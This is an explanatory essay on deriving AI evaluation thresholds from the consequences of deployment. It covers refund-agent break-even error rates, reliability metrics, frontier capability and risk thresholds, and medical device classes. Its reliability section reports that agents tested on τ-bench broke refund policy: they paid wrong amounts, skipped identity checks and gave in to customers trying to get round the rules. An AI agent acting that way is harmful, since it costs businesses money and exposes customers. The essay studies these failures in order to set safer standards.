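# Setting AI evaluation thresholds by the consequences of deployment

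## What an evaluation threshold permits

An evaluation threshold is a test result at which a decision about an AI system changes, such as whether a company may release it or has to add safeguards first. The test usually yields one number, often the share of tasks the model completed correctly. The model can then be used for many different jobs on the basis of that number, even though errors do much more harm in some jobs than in others.

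A shop might use a language model to handle refund requests. The model reads each request, checks the order record and judges whether the refund is valid. The shop could send that judgement to a clerk, who decides whether to pay, or let the model issue refunds itself through the payment system. The model's test score is the same either way, but its errors have different consequences. If it gets 20 requests in every 1,000 wrong, the clerk receives 20 bad recommendations and has a chance to stop them. Without the clerk, the shop pays people with no claim or refuses people with a good one, and it may discover the mistake only when someone complains.

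Companies already sell the second arrangement. AWS's *Amazon Connect introduces agentic self-service* (2025) announced call-centre software in which an AI agent, meaning a model that can use tools and take actions, looks up an order and processes a refund. The software could hand the caller to a live representative at any point. A year later, Wheatley's *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (2026) reported that the updated agent verifies the order, confirms that the wrong item arrived, generates a return address and issues the refund. It passes the case to a person only if the sum exceeds a limit the company approved in advance or the case needs human judgement.

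That refund limit caps the cost of any one error without changing the model's accuracy. The assessment should therefore cover the whole deployment, which includes the model and its tools, permissions, users, safeguards and setting. The central question is whether one test score can justify using the model both as the clerk's assistant and as the automatic payer. If it can't, someone has to work out the score each use needs from what happens when the system fails.

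### Capability, reliability and consequence

A capability score measures how well a model does a set of test tasks, usually as its average success with one attempt at each. Reliability is the probability that a system does its task without unacceptable effects, under stated conditions and over a stated number of uses or hours. A reliability score estimates that probability or measures some part of it, such as whether the system gives the same result twice.

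An agent's accuracy can rise without a matching rise in its reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. τ-bench simulates customer-service conversations in which the agent can issue refunds, change bookings and process cancellations. GAIA sets general assistant tasks such as web browsing and file handling. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions and injected faults into the tools. Over those two years, accuracy rose substantially, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Because they used only two benchmarks, with one surrounding program for each, the size of the gap may not carry over to other tasks, other set-ups or later models, but accuracy and reliability are distinct quantities whatever its size.

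Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency by taking the share p of successful runs for each task, computing (2p − 1)², and averaging the results over all tasks. Suppose two agents both complete 90% of refund cases. The first always succeeds on nine kinds of request out of ten and always fails on the tenth, so its consistency is 1. The second has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any request, so its consistency over many runs is 0.64. A shop can use the first agent if it sends the tenth kind of request to a clerk. It can't separate out the second agent's failures in this way unless the agent's stated confidence flags them. Rabanser and colleagues found that this ability has generally improved in recent models on τ-bench, but they found no notable improvement on GAIA.

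How much this matters depends on who acts on the output. In an advisory use, a person decides whether to act on the output, while in an acting use it takes effect without a person approving each case. Rabanser and colleagues argue that required reliability should rise with autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. They point to AI coding assistants, which spread widely despite imperfect reliability because programmers review the code before it takes effect.

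The line between advising and acting is not always clear. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists among recent failures an Air Canada chatbot that gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares. The chatbot only supplied information, which a customer could in principle have ignored, so by the definition above the use was advisory. But a customer asking an airline about its own fares is poorly placed to spot a wrong answer. Rabanser and colleagues class customer-service chatbots as automation because there is no human buffer between the output and its effect. A person who receives the output lowers the score a system needs, but only to the extent that the person catches errors.

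Severity is how bad the harm from a failure would be, regardless of how likely the failure is. Both papers estimate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity if it occurs. Rabanser and colleagues score severity as 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Multiplying the two can mislead. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 8% of tasks has a risk of 0.02, and so does an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 2% of them. If the first sends clumsy apologies and the second exposes customers' personal data, few businesses would consider them equally risky. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability average because averaging would hide rare disasters, but the expected severity in their safety score is also an average. Pan and colleagues warn that severity in agents tends to have a heavy tail, with most failures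 harmless and a few catastrophic.

Consequence tiers are one way to prevent a large number of successful small refunds from offsetting a severe failure. Each use is assigned a tier according to the harm its failure could cause, and the tier sets how much evidence or reliability the use requires. Severe failures therefore have their own limit. Industrial engineers have long used four such tiers, called safety integrity levels.

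### Good enough to use, able enough to be dangerous

People use the word "threshold" for two things. A minimum performance requirement is the accuracy or reliability a system must reach before anyone may use it for a given purpose. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A high score helps a system meet a performance requirement, but it can also mean that the system needs those safeguards. Strong results on biology questions, for instance, are evidence both that a model would be useful as a laboratory assistant and that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

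AI developers' published policies rely mainly on capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve such policies and describes their thresholds as points at which specific capabilities would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this mechanism an "if-then commitment", in which the developer commits in advance to a specific response if a model reaches the threshold. According to the report, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold.

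When the evidence is unclear, the cautious assumption is that a system has failed a minimum performance requirement but that a model has reached a capability threshold. Testers who underrate a useful refund agent delay its deployment, while testers who underrate a dangerous model's capabilities cause it to be released without the safeguards it needs.

The useful statistic depends on whether the concern is misuse or reliability. Suppose a model succeeds at a task half the time, independently on each attempt. The chance of at least one success in five attempts is about 97%, and the chance of five successes in a row is about 3%. Researchers call these pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. Someone who wants to misuse a model can often retry until it works, so pass@k is closer to what a capability threshold should measure. A shop whose agent pays refunds needs the agent to be right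 every time, so pass^k is the relevant statistic. Rabanser and colleagues found that, across the models they tested, agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently.

A result on one kind of threshold is therefore poor evidence on the other. A developer may test a model for help with weapons or cyberattacks, find it well below the danger level and release it. Those tests don't show that the model can pay refunds correctly. This matters most for a general-purpose model, which others build into many products. The developer can check for dangerous abilities before release, but the minimum performance requirement falls largely to whoever builds the product and knows what a failure there would do.

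Terminology adds to the confusion. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) note in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that some practitioners use "capability threshold" to mean a level of ability paired with adequate safeguards, while others could take it to mean the ability alone. Here it means the ability alone, and safeguards are the response to it. Of the 379 experts invited to take the survey, 166 responded. They generally agreed that different decisions need different types of threshold based on different measures, which could include deployment context and level of autonomy. They also generally agreed that not every threshold should concern the model. They did not agree on how to justify any particular threshold. The survey had no direct question about whether thresholds are the right tool, so its support for having several kinds is weaker than the agreement suggests.

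### What a reliability claim has to contain

"This agent is 98% reliable" means very little by itself. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use (which they call the operational envelope), and evidence. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards agency's guidance on AI risk, similarly adopts an international standard's definition of reliability as performing as required, without failure, "for a given time interval, under given conditions".

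Defining failure is harder than marking answers right or wrong. If a refund agent pays the correct sum to the correct customer but skips the identity check, Pan and colleagues would count that as a failure because the process broke a rule. In their τ-bench analysis, Rabanser and colleagues looked for four kinds of violation: unauthorised changes, wrong transaction amounts, missing identity checks and giving in to customers who tried to get round the policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations in every model.

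Handoffs to people are a harder case. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that its reasoning lacks support and passes the matter to a human. AWS's update, as Wheatley describes it, includes tools that help a company find agents that are "underperforming and forcing too many handoffs". Both views are defensible, since a needless handoff wastes a clerk's time and a needed one prevents a wrong payment. But firms have to define which handoffs count as failures before testing, because two firms with different definitions could test the same agent on the same cases and report different failure rates.

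The conditions of use cover who uses the system, what inputs it receives, which tools it has and whether anyone is trying to deceive it. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their study, so a shop can infer little from their scores about how a system would handle organised refund fraud. A fault can also arise from how components interact. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current and a technician follows it, although no single component appears to have failed.

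A rate also needs a denominator. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 occasions on which self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode during road tests in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies ranked differently by raw count than by count per mile. For a refund agent, the denominator is the number of refund requests, or perhaps hours of operation, and the claim has to specify which.

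Finally, evidence has to come from those conditions and from the system actually in use. NIST advises pairing accuracy figures with realistic test sets that represent expected use. Even a well-known test can fail to measure what it is meant to. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, and Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, separates tests of a model's outputs from tests of its effect on people and connected systems. It cautions that a good result on an evaluation task does not ensure good performance in real use. Evidence also goes out of date when the system changes. Pan and colleagues call for documenting any change to the prompt, model, tools or workflow and retesting the affected parts.

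AWS's headline claim, that its software recognises a caller's intent with more than 90% accuracy, is a fair test of these conditions. Before relying on it, a buyer would want to know what counts as a wrong guess, which callers AWS measured and whether the buyer's customers resemble them. The buyer would also need to know what the software does after each guess. At the same accuracy, showing a caller the wrong help page wastes a few seconds, while starting an unwanted return causes rather more trouble.

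### From consequence to threshold

NIST leaves the exact threshold values to human judgement. That judgement can still follow an order, so that other people can check it:

1. Classify the use. Establish whether the system advises or acts, and put the use in a consequence tier according to the worst harm a failure could plausibly cause.
2. Derive the tolerable failure rate, which is the highest rate of failure, per use or per hour, that the people responsible will accept for that deployment.
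3. Decide what credit human review earns. The relevant quantity is the catch rate, the share of errors that a reviewer or another safeguard stops before they cause harm.
4. Check that the available test results apply to the use. A test of refund advice may not exercise the payment tools at all.
5. Test the system against the target, with enough trials to tell an acceptable failure rate from an unacceptable one.
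6. Reclassify when the use changes. A shop that raises its automatic refund limit from $50 to $5,000 has the same model and the same test score as the day before, and it has to start again from the first step.

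## Working out the failure rate a use can tolerate

Every use of an AI system has an error rate above which it does more harm than good. Suppose each correct output brings a benefit b, each wrong one causes a loss L, and a share p of outputs are wrong. The average benefit per output is then (1 − p)b and the average loss is pL, so the use is worthwhile only if p is below b/(b + L).

Invented figures for the refund shop show how much the tolerable error rate can differ between two uses. Suppose that when the model advises a clerk, a correct recommendation saves $2 of the clerk's time and a wrong one costs $20 on average. The break-even error rate is 2/22, or about 9%. When the model pays refunds itself, suppose a correct decision saves $5 and a wrong payment costs $2,000, because the shop sells expensive cameras. The break-even rate is now 5/2,005, or about 0.25%. A model that gets 2% of requests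 wrong would earn the shop about $1.56 per request when advising a clerk, but lose it about $35 per request when paying refunds itself.

If a wrong payment costs $2,000 whoever approves it, the average loss per bad recommendation is $20 only if the clerk stops 99 out of 100. If the clerk stops only 90, the average loss rises to $200, and the break-even error rate for advice drops from 9% to about 1%. Even the advisory use would then lose money at a 2% error rate.

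Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, tested a rule of this form on programs that coordinate a team by inferring what each teammate wants or knows. They varied how much harm a wrong action did in a task-assignment problem, a foraging game and the card game Hanabi. In all three, the greater the harm, the more accurate the inferences had to be before acting on them beat ignoring them. They conclude that the bar "belongs to the deployment, not the module". In two of the three, the required accuracy stayed the same for errors that could not cause that harm. For example, if the refund agent sometimes misspells customers' names but this never affects a payment, a higher refund limit is no reason to require better spelling.

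Testers can build the same rule into a benchmark. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that test instructions state how confident a model should be before it answers and set a matching penalty for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing, the penalty is 1 point for a 50% confidence target and 9 points for a 90% target. Ideally the penalty would reflect real harm, but the paper calls that impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Testers can report results at several penalties, but the shop still has to work out which one matches its losses.

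### Comparing with the current arrangement

The shop already handles refunds somehow, so the system should usually be compared with the current process. Suppose a clerk working alone costs $5 per request and pays wrongly in 1% of cases. Replacing the clerk saves that $5, so the switch saves money overall as long as the system's error rate stays below 1% + 5/2,000, or 1.25%. If the clerk erred only once in 1,000 requests, the limit would be 0.35%. In both cases, the $5 saving offsets a quarter of a percentage point of extra error.

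*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) derives a similar formula for choosing between an agent that acts and a chat assistant that advises. The agent's reliability must be at least the assistant's, plus the extra time and effort the agent takes divided by the average loss from a failure. An agent that saves time may therefore be slightly less reliable than the assistant, but this allowance shrinks as the loss from a failure grows. The formula uses the same average loss for both, which leaves out the chance that a person stops the assistant's errors, so it is probably too lenient towards agents.

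The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out from known error rates how serious an error a use can tolerate. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies it to an older experiment in which consultants did a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants without the model were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes. Those with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes but were right only 60% of the time. They were 11.5 minutes faster and 24.5 percentage points less accurate, so the model saved time overall only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes. Current models would give different figures, but the calculation needs only the times and error rates with and without the model.

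The comparison should include not deploying a system at all, because a useless system can have a low expected loss. In *CostNav*, Kim, Seong and colleagues (2025) simulated robot food deliveries with seven navigation methods and put prices on late arrivals, spoiled food, injured pedestrians and damaged property. All seven methods lost money, so not using the robots would have been better than any of them. The most successful method met the delivery standard in 70% of runs and lost $28.40 per run. The method with the smallest loss, $15.75 per run, barely moved the robot, and 91% of its runs timed out.

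Some organisations don't accept extra errors in exchange for savings. *Measuring Reliability*, a training card for UK defence projects, requires an AI system that replaces people or established methods to be at least as reliable as they were. Under that rule, the refund system's error rate can be no higher than the clerk's 1%. This seems the better rule when the people affected by the errors don't share in the savings.

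The baseline has to stay fixed, however. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that AI developers compare a new model with human performance, their own previous model or competitors' models. It warns that shifting baselines can let total risk grow undetected. A shop that compares each upgrade only with the last one, and dismisses small increases in errors as noise, could end up with a system far worse than the clerk even though every upgrade passed its test.

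### From one use to a whole deployment

The break-even rate is a figure for one average use. To find out how much harm a deployment does over a month or a year, the shop needs more terms:

expected harm = number of uses × error rate × (1 − catch rate) × average harm per uncaught error

The same model, with the same 2% error rate, gives very different results as the other terms change. These figures are invented too.

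| Arrangement | Requests per month | Catch rate | Harm per uncaught error | Expected harm per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model pays, no review | 1,000 | 0% | $2,000 | $40,000 |
| Clerk approves each payment | 1,000 | 90% | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Model pays, ten times the volume | 10,000 | 0% | $2,000 | $400,000 |
| Model pays, shop recovers three-quarters of the money | 1,000 | 0% | $500 | $10,000 |

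Volume matters particularly when the AI acts on its own, because no clerk limits how many requests it handles. If the shop can bear $1,000 of harm a month, it can tolerate an error rate of 0.05% when it pays 1,000 requests a month automatically, but only 0.005% when it pays 10,000. The break-even rate is 0.25% at either volume. The shop should use the lower of the break-even rate and the rate its monthly harm limit allows.

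Reversibility lowers the harm per error, as in the table's last row. Slow detection increases the number of errors, especially when a fault repeats. Suppose an update makes the agent pay 20 people a day who aren't owed anything. A shop that checks its accounts every night loses $40,000 before it stops the agent, while one that checks every 30 days loses $1.2 million.

A safeguard that relies on several copies of a model can fail if the copies share errors. Suppose a shop uses one copy to check another's decisions on refund requests, and each copy is wrong 20% of the time. Both are wrong 4% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they always err together. Beaumaster and Schrater compared how well language models, from GPT-5.4-mini to Claude Opus 5.5, read Hanabi teammates they had evidence about. Error fell from 32% to 11% across that range, but the chance that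 all three observers misread the same teammate fell only from 16% to 9%. If the errors had been independent, that chance would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%. The shop can't assume that the 9% from Hanabi applies to refund requests, but it should measure how often its checks fail together before treating them as independent. Shared errors can also help when a single error is enough to spoil the result. Two copies that always err together would then spoil it 20% of the time, compared with 36% for two copies with independent errors.

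### Who should set the number

Medicine has had the break-even rule for decades. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the physicians Pauker and Kassirer's model of how a doctor should decide on treatment without knowing for certain whether the patient has the disease. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. The doctor can therefore accept a chance of being wrong of up to B/(B + H), which is the same formula as the refund rule.

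In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of a diagnostic test, which produces two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests in between. A shop could handle refund claims the same way, with the clerk's review as the test. The shop would pay at once when the model is very confident that a claim is valid, refuse when the model is very confident that it isn't, and send the rest to the clerk.

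Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors have not used the model widely because its thresholds looked implausibly far from actual practice. They suggest that some of the gap comes from counting an outcome twice, once in the probability of disease and again in the harm. The shop would make a similar mistake if it multiplied the $20 loss by (1 − catch rate), because the $20 already accounts for the clerk's catches. They also point out that patients value outcomes differently. In their revised formula, a patient who gives twice the weight to the harm of treatment needs twice the probability of disease before treatment is worthwhile.

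Philosophers had by then argued over whether the person who gathers the evidence should make such judgements. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, held that scientists can't avoid them, because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on "how serious a mistake would be". Rudner would demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered what probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project scientists had required before the first atomic detonation, and whether anyone had asked them in those terms.

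*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) bases a release rule on this idea. If a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, the evidence has to bring those odds down to 1 in 100. By the paper's calculation, this takes at least 915 trials if the harm rate is one in 100, and 92,097 if it is one in 10,000.

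Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should report probabilities and leave acceptance to others. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The same evidence might justify giving it to pet monkeys but not to children, and the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" doesn't specify which of them will receive it. Applying the strictest standard everywhere would be wrong for every less demanding use. The scientist can give the doctor and the vet the same probability and let each decide, or make a separate decision for each use.

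Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p accepts the hypothesis that the probability is p, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists don't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also conceded that physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probability attached.

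For general-purpose models, Jeffrey seems mostly right. The developer doesn't know whether a buyer will use the model to draft emails or to pay refunds, so any single pass mark will be too strict for some buyers and too lax for others. The developer would do better to publish error rates for each kind of task, with their uncertainty, and let each buyer weigh the consequences of errors in its own use. But a buyer that defines failure differently can't use those rates unless the developer also publishes its definitions and the individual results.

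Jeffrey's division of labour also works best when the person deciding bears the loss from a mistake. The shop pays for wrong refunds, but customers bear the loss when it turns down valid claims, so the shop has an incentive to leave their losses out of L.

### Why averages fail for rare catastrophes

Suppose the refund agent can, very rarely, do something that costs the shop $50 million and bankrupts it. With a gain of $5 per refund, the break-even rule allows a one in ten million chance of this per refund. At a million refunds a year, that is nearly a 10% chance of bankruptcy each year. The expected gains equal the expected losses, but a bankrupt shop can't make up its loss with gains from later refunds. Ordinary tests also couldn't confirm a rate as low as one in ten million. And if the catastrophe injured people instead of bankrupting the shop, the $5 gains would go to someone other than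 the victims.

An alternative is the minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A shop that followed it would never automate a refund. Jeffrey considered the rule too cautious to be profitable as a general policy. He accepted that maximum caution is sometimes right, but said no one had explained when.

Safety regulators have mostly capped the probability of severe outcomes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples from several industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two such limits, many industries require risk to be "as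 low as reasonably practicable", so the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Some limits tighten faster than the harm grows. The Dutch nuclear limit is one in 100,000 per year for an accident that kills ten people, one in ten million for 100 deaths and one in a billion for 1,000. When the number of deaths rises tenfold, the permitted probability falls by a factor of 100, whereas under a rule based on expected deaths it would fall only by a factor of ten.

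Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from other industries or countries, and few appear to have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year.

### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

A risk threshold applies this approach to the most capable general-purpose models. It limits how likely a given harm can become. For example, it might require that a model not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company would first set the acceptable risk, then map how a model's abilities could lead to the harm, and estimate the level of ability at which the risk would become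 too high without further safeguards. It would then base day-to-day decisions mainly on tests for that level of ability.

The main argument for risk thresholds is that they concern harm to society directly, while a capability is only a proxy for it. Measuring risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would also stop a company from unknowingly accepting far more risk from one ability than from another. And a company that fixes its limit in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

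The main argument against this approach is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. Past incidents are few, and the worst outcomes are rare or have never happened. Someone also has to make hard moral choices, such as how much to value a human life, and companies would have an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest limiting this last problem by splitting a scenario into steps and giving each step to different assessors. For a biological attack, one group might estimate the added risk at the planning stage and another at the stage of acquiring materials.

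For these reasons they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. That is sensible given the quality of the estimates, but it leaves a large gap, because a company could find that a capability threshold allows too much risk and still keep it on the grounds that the capability is valuable or the estimate looks unreliable. They think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set the limits, since the harm would fall largely on people outside the company.

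Practice has changed only partly since then. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, providers should estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk and, as CSET explains, compare the estimates with measurable tiers defined in advance. The code also requires a safety margin to allow for tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, improvements after the assessment and safeguards that users get around. Ziosi and colleagues found in April 2026 that developers still relied mostly on capability thresholds, often without such margins.

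*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The developer had promised to bring risk to an "acceptable" level without defining "acceptable", so its capability thresholds served as implicit risk tolerances. According to the assessment, the developer should state the maximum risk it would accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity. Without those figures, an outsider can check whether a model has reached a threshold but not how much risk the developer accepted when it chose that threshold.

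## Medical device classes: what the output is used for

Medical regulators put each product in a class according to its use and the injury a failure could cause. The class determines how much evidence the maker needs and who checks it. Unlike aviation and nuclear regulators, medical regulators rarely start from an acceptable probability of harm. Their classes are consequence tiers that depend on the product's intended purpose, meaning the use the maker declares, so two companies selling the same software can face different rules if they declare different uses.

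A model might assess whether a patient should stay on apixaban, a blood thinner that people with an irregular heartbeat take to prevent strokes. A patient wrongly taken off the drug may have a stroke, and one wrongly kept on it may bleed badly. The model could summarise the guidelines for a doctor, recommend a decision to the doctor or renew the prescription by itself.

### The IMDRF grid

National regulators coordinate their device rules through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) sorts software by the patient's situation and by how much the software's information matters to the decision about care. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reproduces the full grid in *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device*, with IV as the highest category:

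| Role of the software's output | Non-serious situation | Serious situation | Critical situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs decisions about care | I | I | II |
| Drives decisions about care | I | II | III |
| Treats or diagnoses | II | III | IV |

A situation is critical if the patient could die or suffer lasting disability without an accurate and timely diagnosis or treatment. It is serious if accurate and timely diagnosis or treatment matters for avoiding unnecessary procedures or long-term harm. Software treats or diagnoses if its output leads to immediate or near-term action. It drives management if it guides the next test or treatment, for instance by sorting patients by urgency, and it informs management if it only sets out options or background. A program that reads brain scans to tell a stroke caused by a clot from one caused by bleeding is in category IV, because the treatment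 depends on the answer and a delay of minutes can harm the patient.

If an irregular heartbeat counts as a serious condition, the guideline summary for apixaban is in category I, the recommendation is in category II and the automatic renewal is in category III. The same model is therefore two categories higher when its output triggers an action than when its output is background reading.

The rows don't quite match the difference between advisory and acting use, though. The stroke program is in category IV even if a doctor reads its result and chooses the drug, and a program that gave the drug itself would be too. The grid reflects how directly an output leads to treatment, but not whether a person approves each case.

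The 2014 document takes some account of who reads the output. It treats a serious situation as critical if lay people use the software without specialist support. An apixaban recommendation sent straight to the patient would therefore be in category III, one step above the same recommendation sent to a doctor. That seems right, since the patient is less likely to spot a mistake.

The grid has no legal force. JD Supra's *IMDRF Releases International Framework*, published when the framework appeared, noted that it left each member country's legal requirements unchanged. The framework is still current, but IMDRF (2025) has supplemented it with N81, which covers how makers should describe their software and connect its features to particular hazards. IMDRF (2024) described the aim as adding to the 2014 concepts. The extra detail helps when a product's risk depends on more than two factors, but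 N81 doesn't provide a new grid.

### Europe classes the harm from a wrong decision

EU law has four classes of medical device, from I (the lowest) through IIa and IIb to III. Rule 11 of the 2017 Medical Device Regulation covers software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in III if the decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors bodily processes is in IIa, or in IIb if a change in a vital sign could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I, but according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, virtually no medical device software falls into that class.

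Read literally, Rule 11 doesn't distinguish advice from action. A wrong decision about apixaban can kill, so both the recommendation to the doctor and the automatic renewal would be in class III. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group is less strict. It uses the IMDRF grid, matching category IV with class III, category III with IIb, and both lower categories with IIa. Under this guidance, the recommendation would be in class IIa and the automatic renewal in IIb. The guidance doesn't bind courts, so a maker who relies on it takes some legal risk.

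The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro* (2025), published on 16 December 2025, would rewrite Rule 11. The wider package responds to an evaluation that, according to Amand-Eeckhout's (2026) summary for the European Parliament, found unnecessary costs and delays in patients' access to devices. A speaker quoted by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, said the aim for software was to match the class to clinical risk and avoid needlessly high classes.

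Lawyers disagree about how much would change. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) predicts that some software would move to lower classes and then need no outside assessment. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* describes the changes as modest and predicts that almost all medical software will stay in class IIa or above. COCIR, a trade association that includes makers of medical imaging equipment and health software, objects that key terms in the new rule, such as "inform", are too open to interpretation. The objection has some merit, because a maker could often describe the same screen as either informing a decision or driving it.

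Covington, another law firm, said that Parliament and the Council would have to adopt the proposal and would probably revise it first. It expected no change to take effect before the end of 2026, so makers still have to work from the 2017 wording.

### The United States exempts advice a clinician can check

US law, by contrast, has since 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, software must meet four criteria. First, it must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* lists the other three: the software must be intended to display or analyse medical information, to support or give recommendations to a healthcare provider, and to let that provider independently review the basis for the recommendations so as not to rely primarily on them. Cooley's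 *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software meeting all four criteria is "non-device" decision support, which the FDA does not regulate as a device.

None of these criteria mentions severity. A program that recommends whether to continue apixaban could be exempt in the United States and in class III under a literal reading of the European rule. In the terms of the harm formula, the American approach assumes that doctors have a high catch rate but doesn't require anyone to measure it. Doctors who can check a recommendation may not do so, and in experiments clinicians have followed wrong advice that they could have questioned. If the program is a language model, the reasons it prints may also not be the ones that produced its answer.

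The FDA revised its reading of the exemption on 6 January 2026, then superseded that version with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January, which is now in force. The revision allows some software to give a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, whereas the previous guidance expected a list of options. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency now also treats time pressure as a reason a clinician may be unable to review a recommendation independently, but still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical. National Law Review adds that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is. Considering time pressure comes closer to using a catch rate, since a doctor with ten seconds will stop fewer errors than one with ten minutes.

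Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that FDA Commissioner Makary presented the revision and new guidance on wellness products as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. They note that neither document specifically mentions AI and that the agency issued both without seeking public comment, which they consider unusual for changes of this size.

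### What a higher class requires

A European maker can certify most class I software itself. From class IIa upwards, the maker needs a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses whether the device meets the law. Crowell's *European Commission Proposes Simplifying the Rules on EU Medical and In Vitro* notes that the safety and performance requirements also become stricter with class. The notified body examines a sample of the maker's technical files in classes IIa and IIb, and the file for every device in class III. Makers of class III devices generally have to run clinical investigations. Makers must update their safety reports every year in classes IIb and III, and every two years in class IIa.

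The United States has three device classes. Most class I devices reach the market without prior review. The maker of a class II device usually has to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device can go through a separate review. A class III device needs full approval, normally based on clinical trials.

Neither American nor European device classes set a maximum error rate. Class II in the United States covers powered wheelchairs and pregnancy tests as well as diagnostic software, so one figure for the whole class would make no sense. Regulators and manufacturers instead set figures for particular products. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a class II system that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images. Under targets set before its 900-patient trial, the system had to detect more than 85% of patients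 with the disease and correctly clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It detected about 87% and correctly cleared about 91%. For rapid flu tests, the FDA has gone further and written minimum accuracy figures into the rule for that type of device.

Someone setting a threshold for the apixaban model can therefore use the device class to learn how much evidence regulators will want and who will examine it. They still have to calculate the tolerable failure rate from the harm.

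### Model influence and decision consequence

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40 (verification and validation), a standard for computer simulations of medical devices, such as a simulation of the stress on a hip implant. Engineers first define the question the model will help answer and the context of use, meaning the model's exact role in answering it. They then assess model risk from two separate factors. Model influence is the weight the model's output carries compared with other evidence, and decision consequence is the harm that could follow from a wrong decision.

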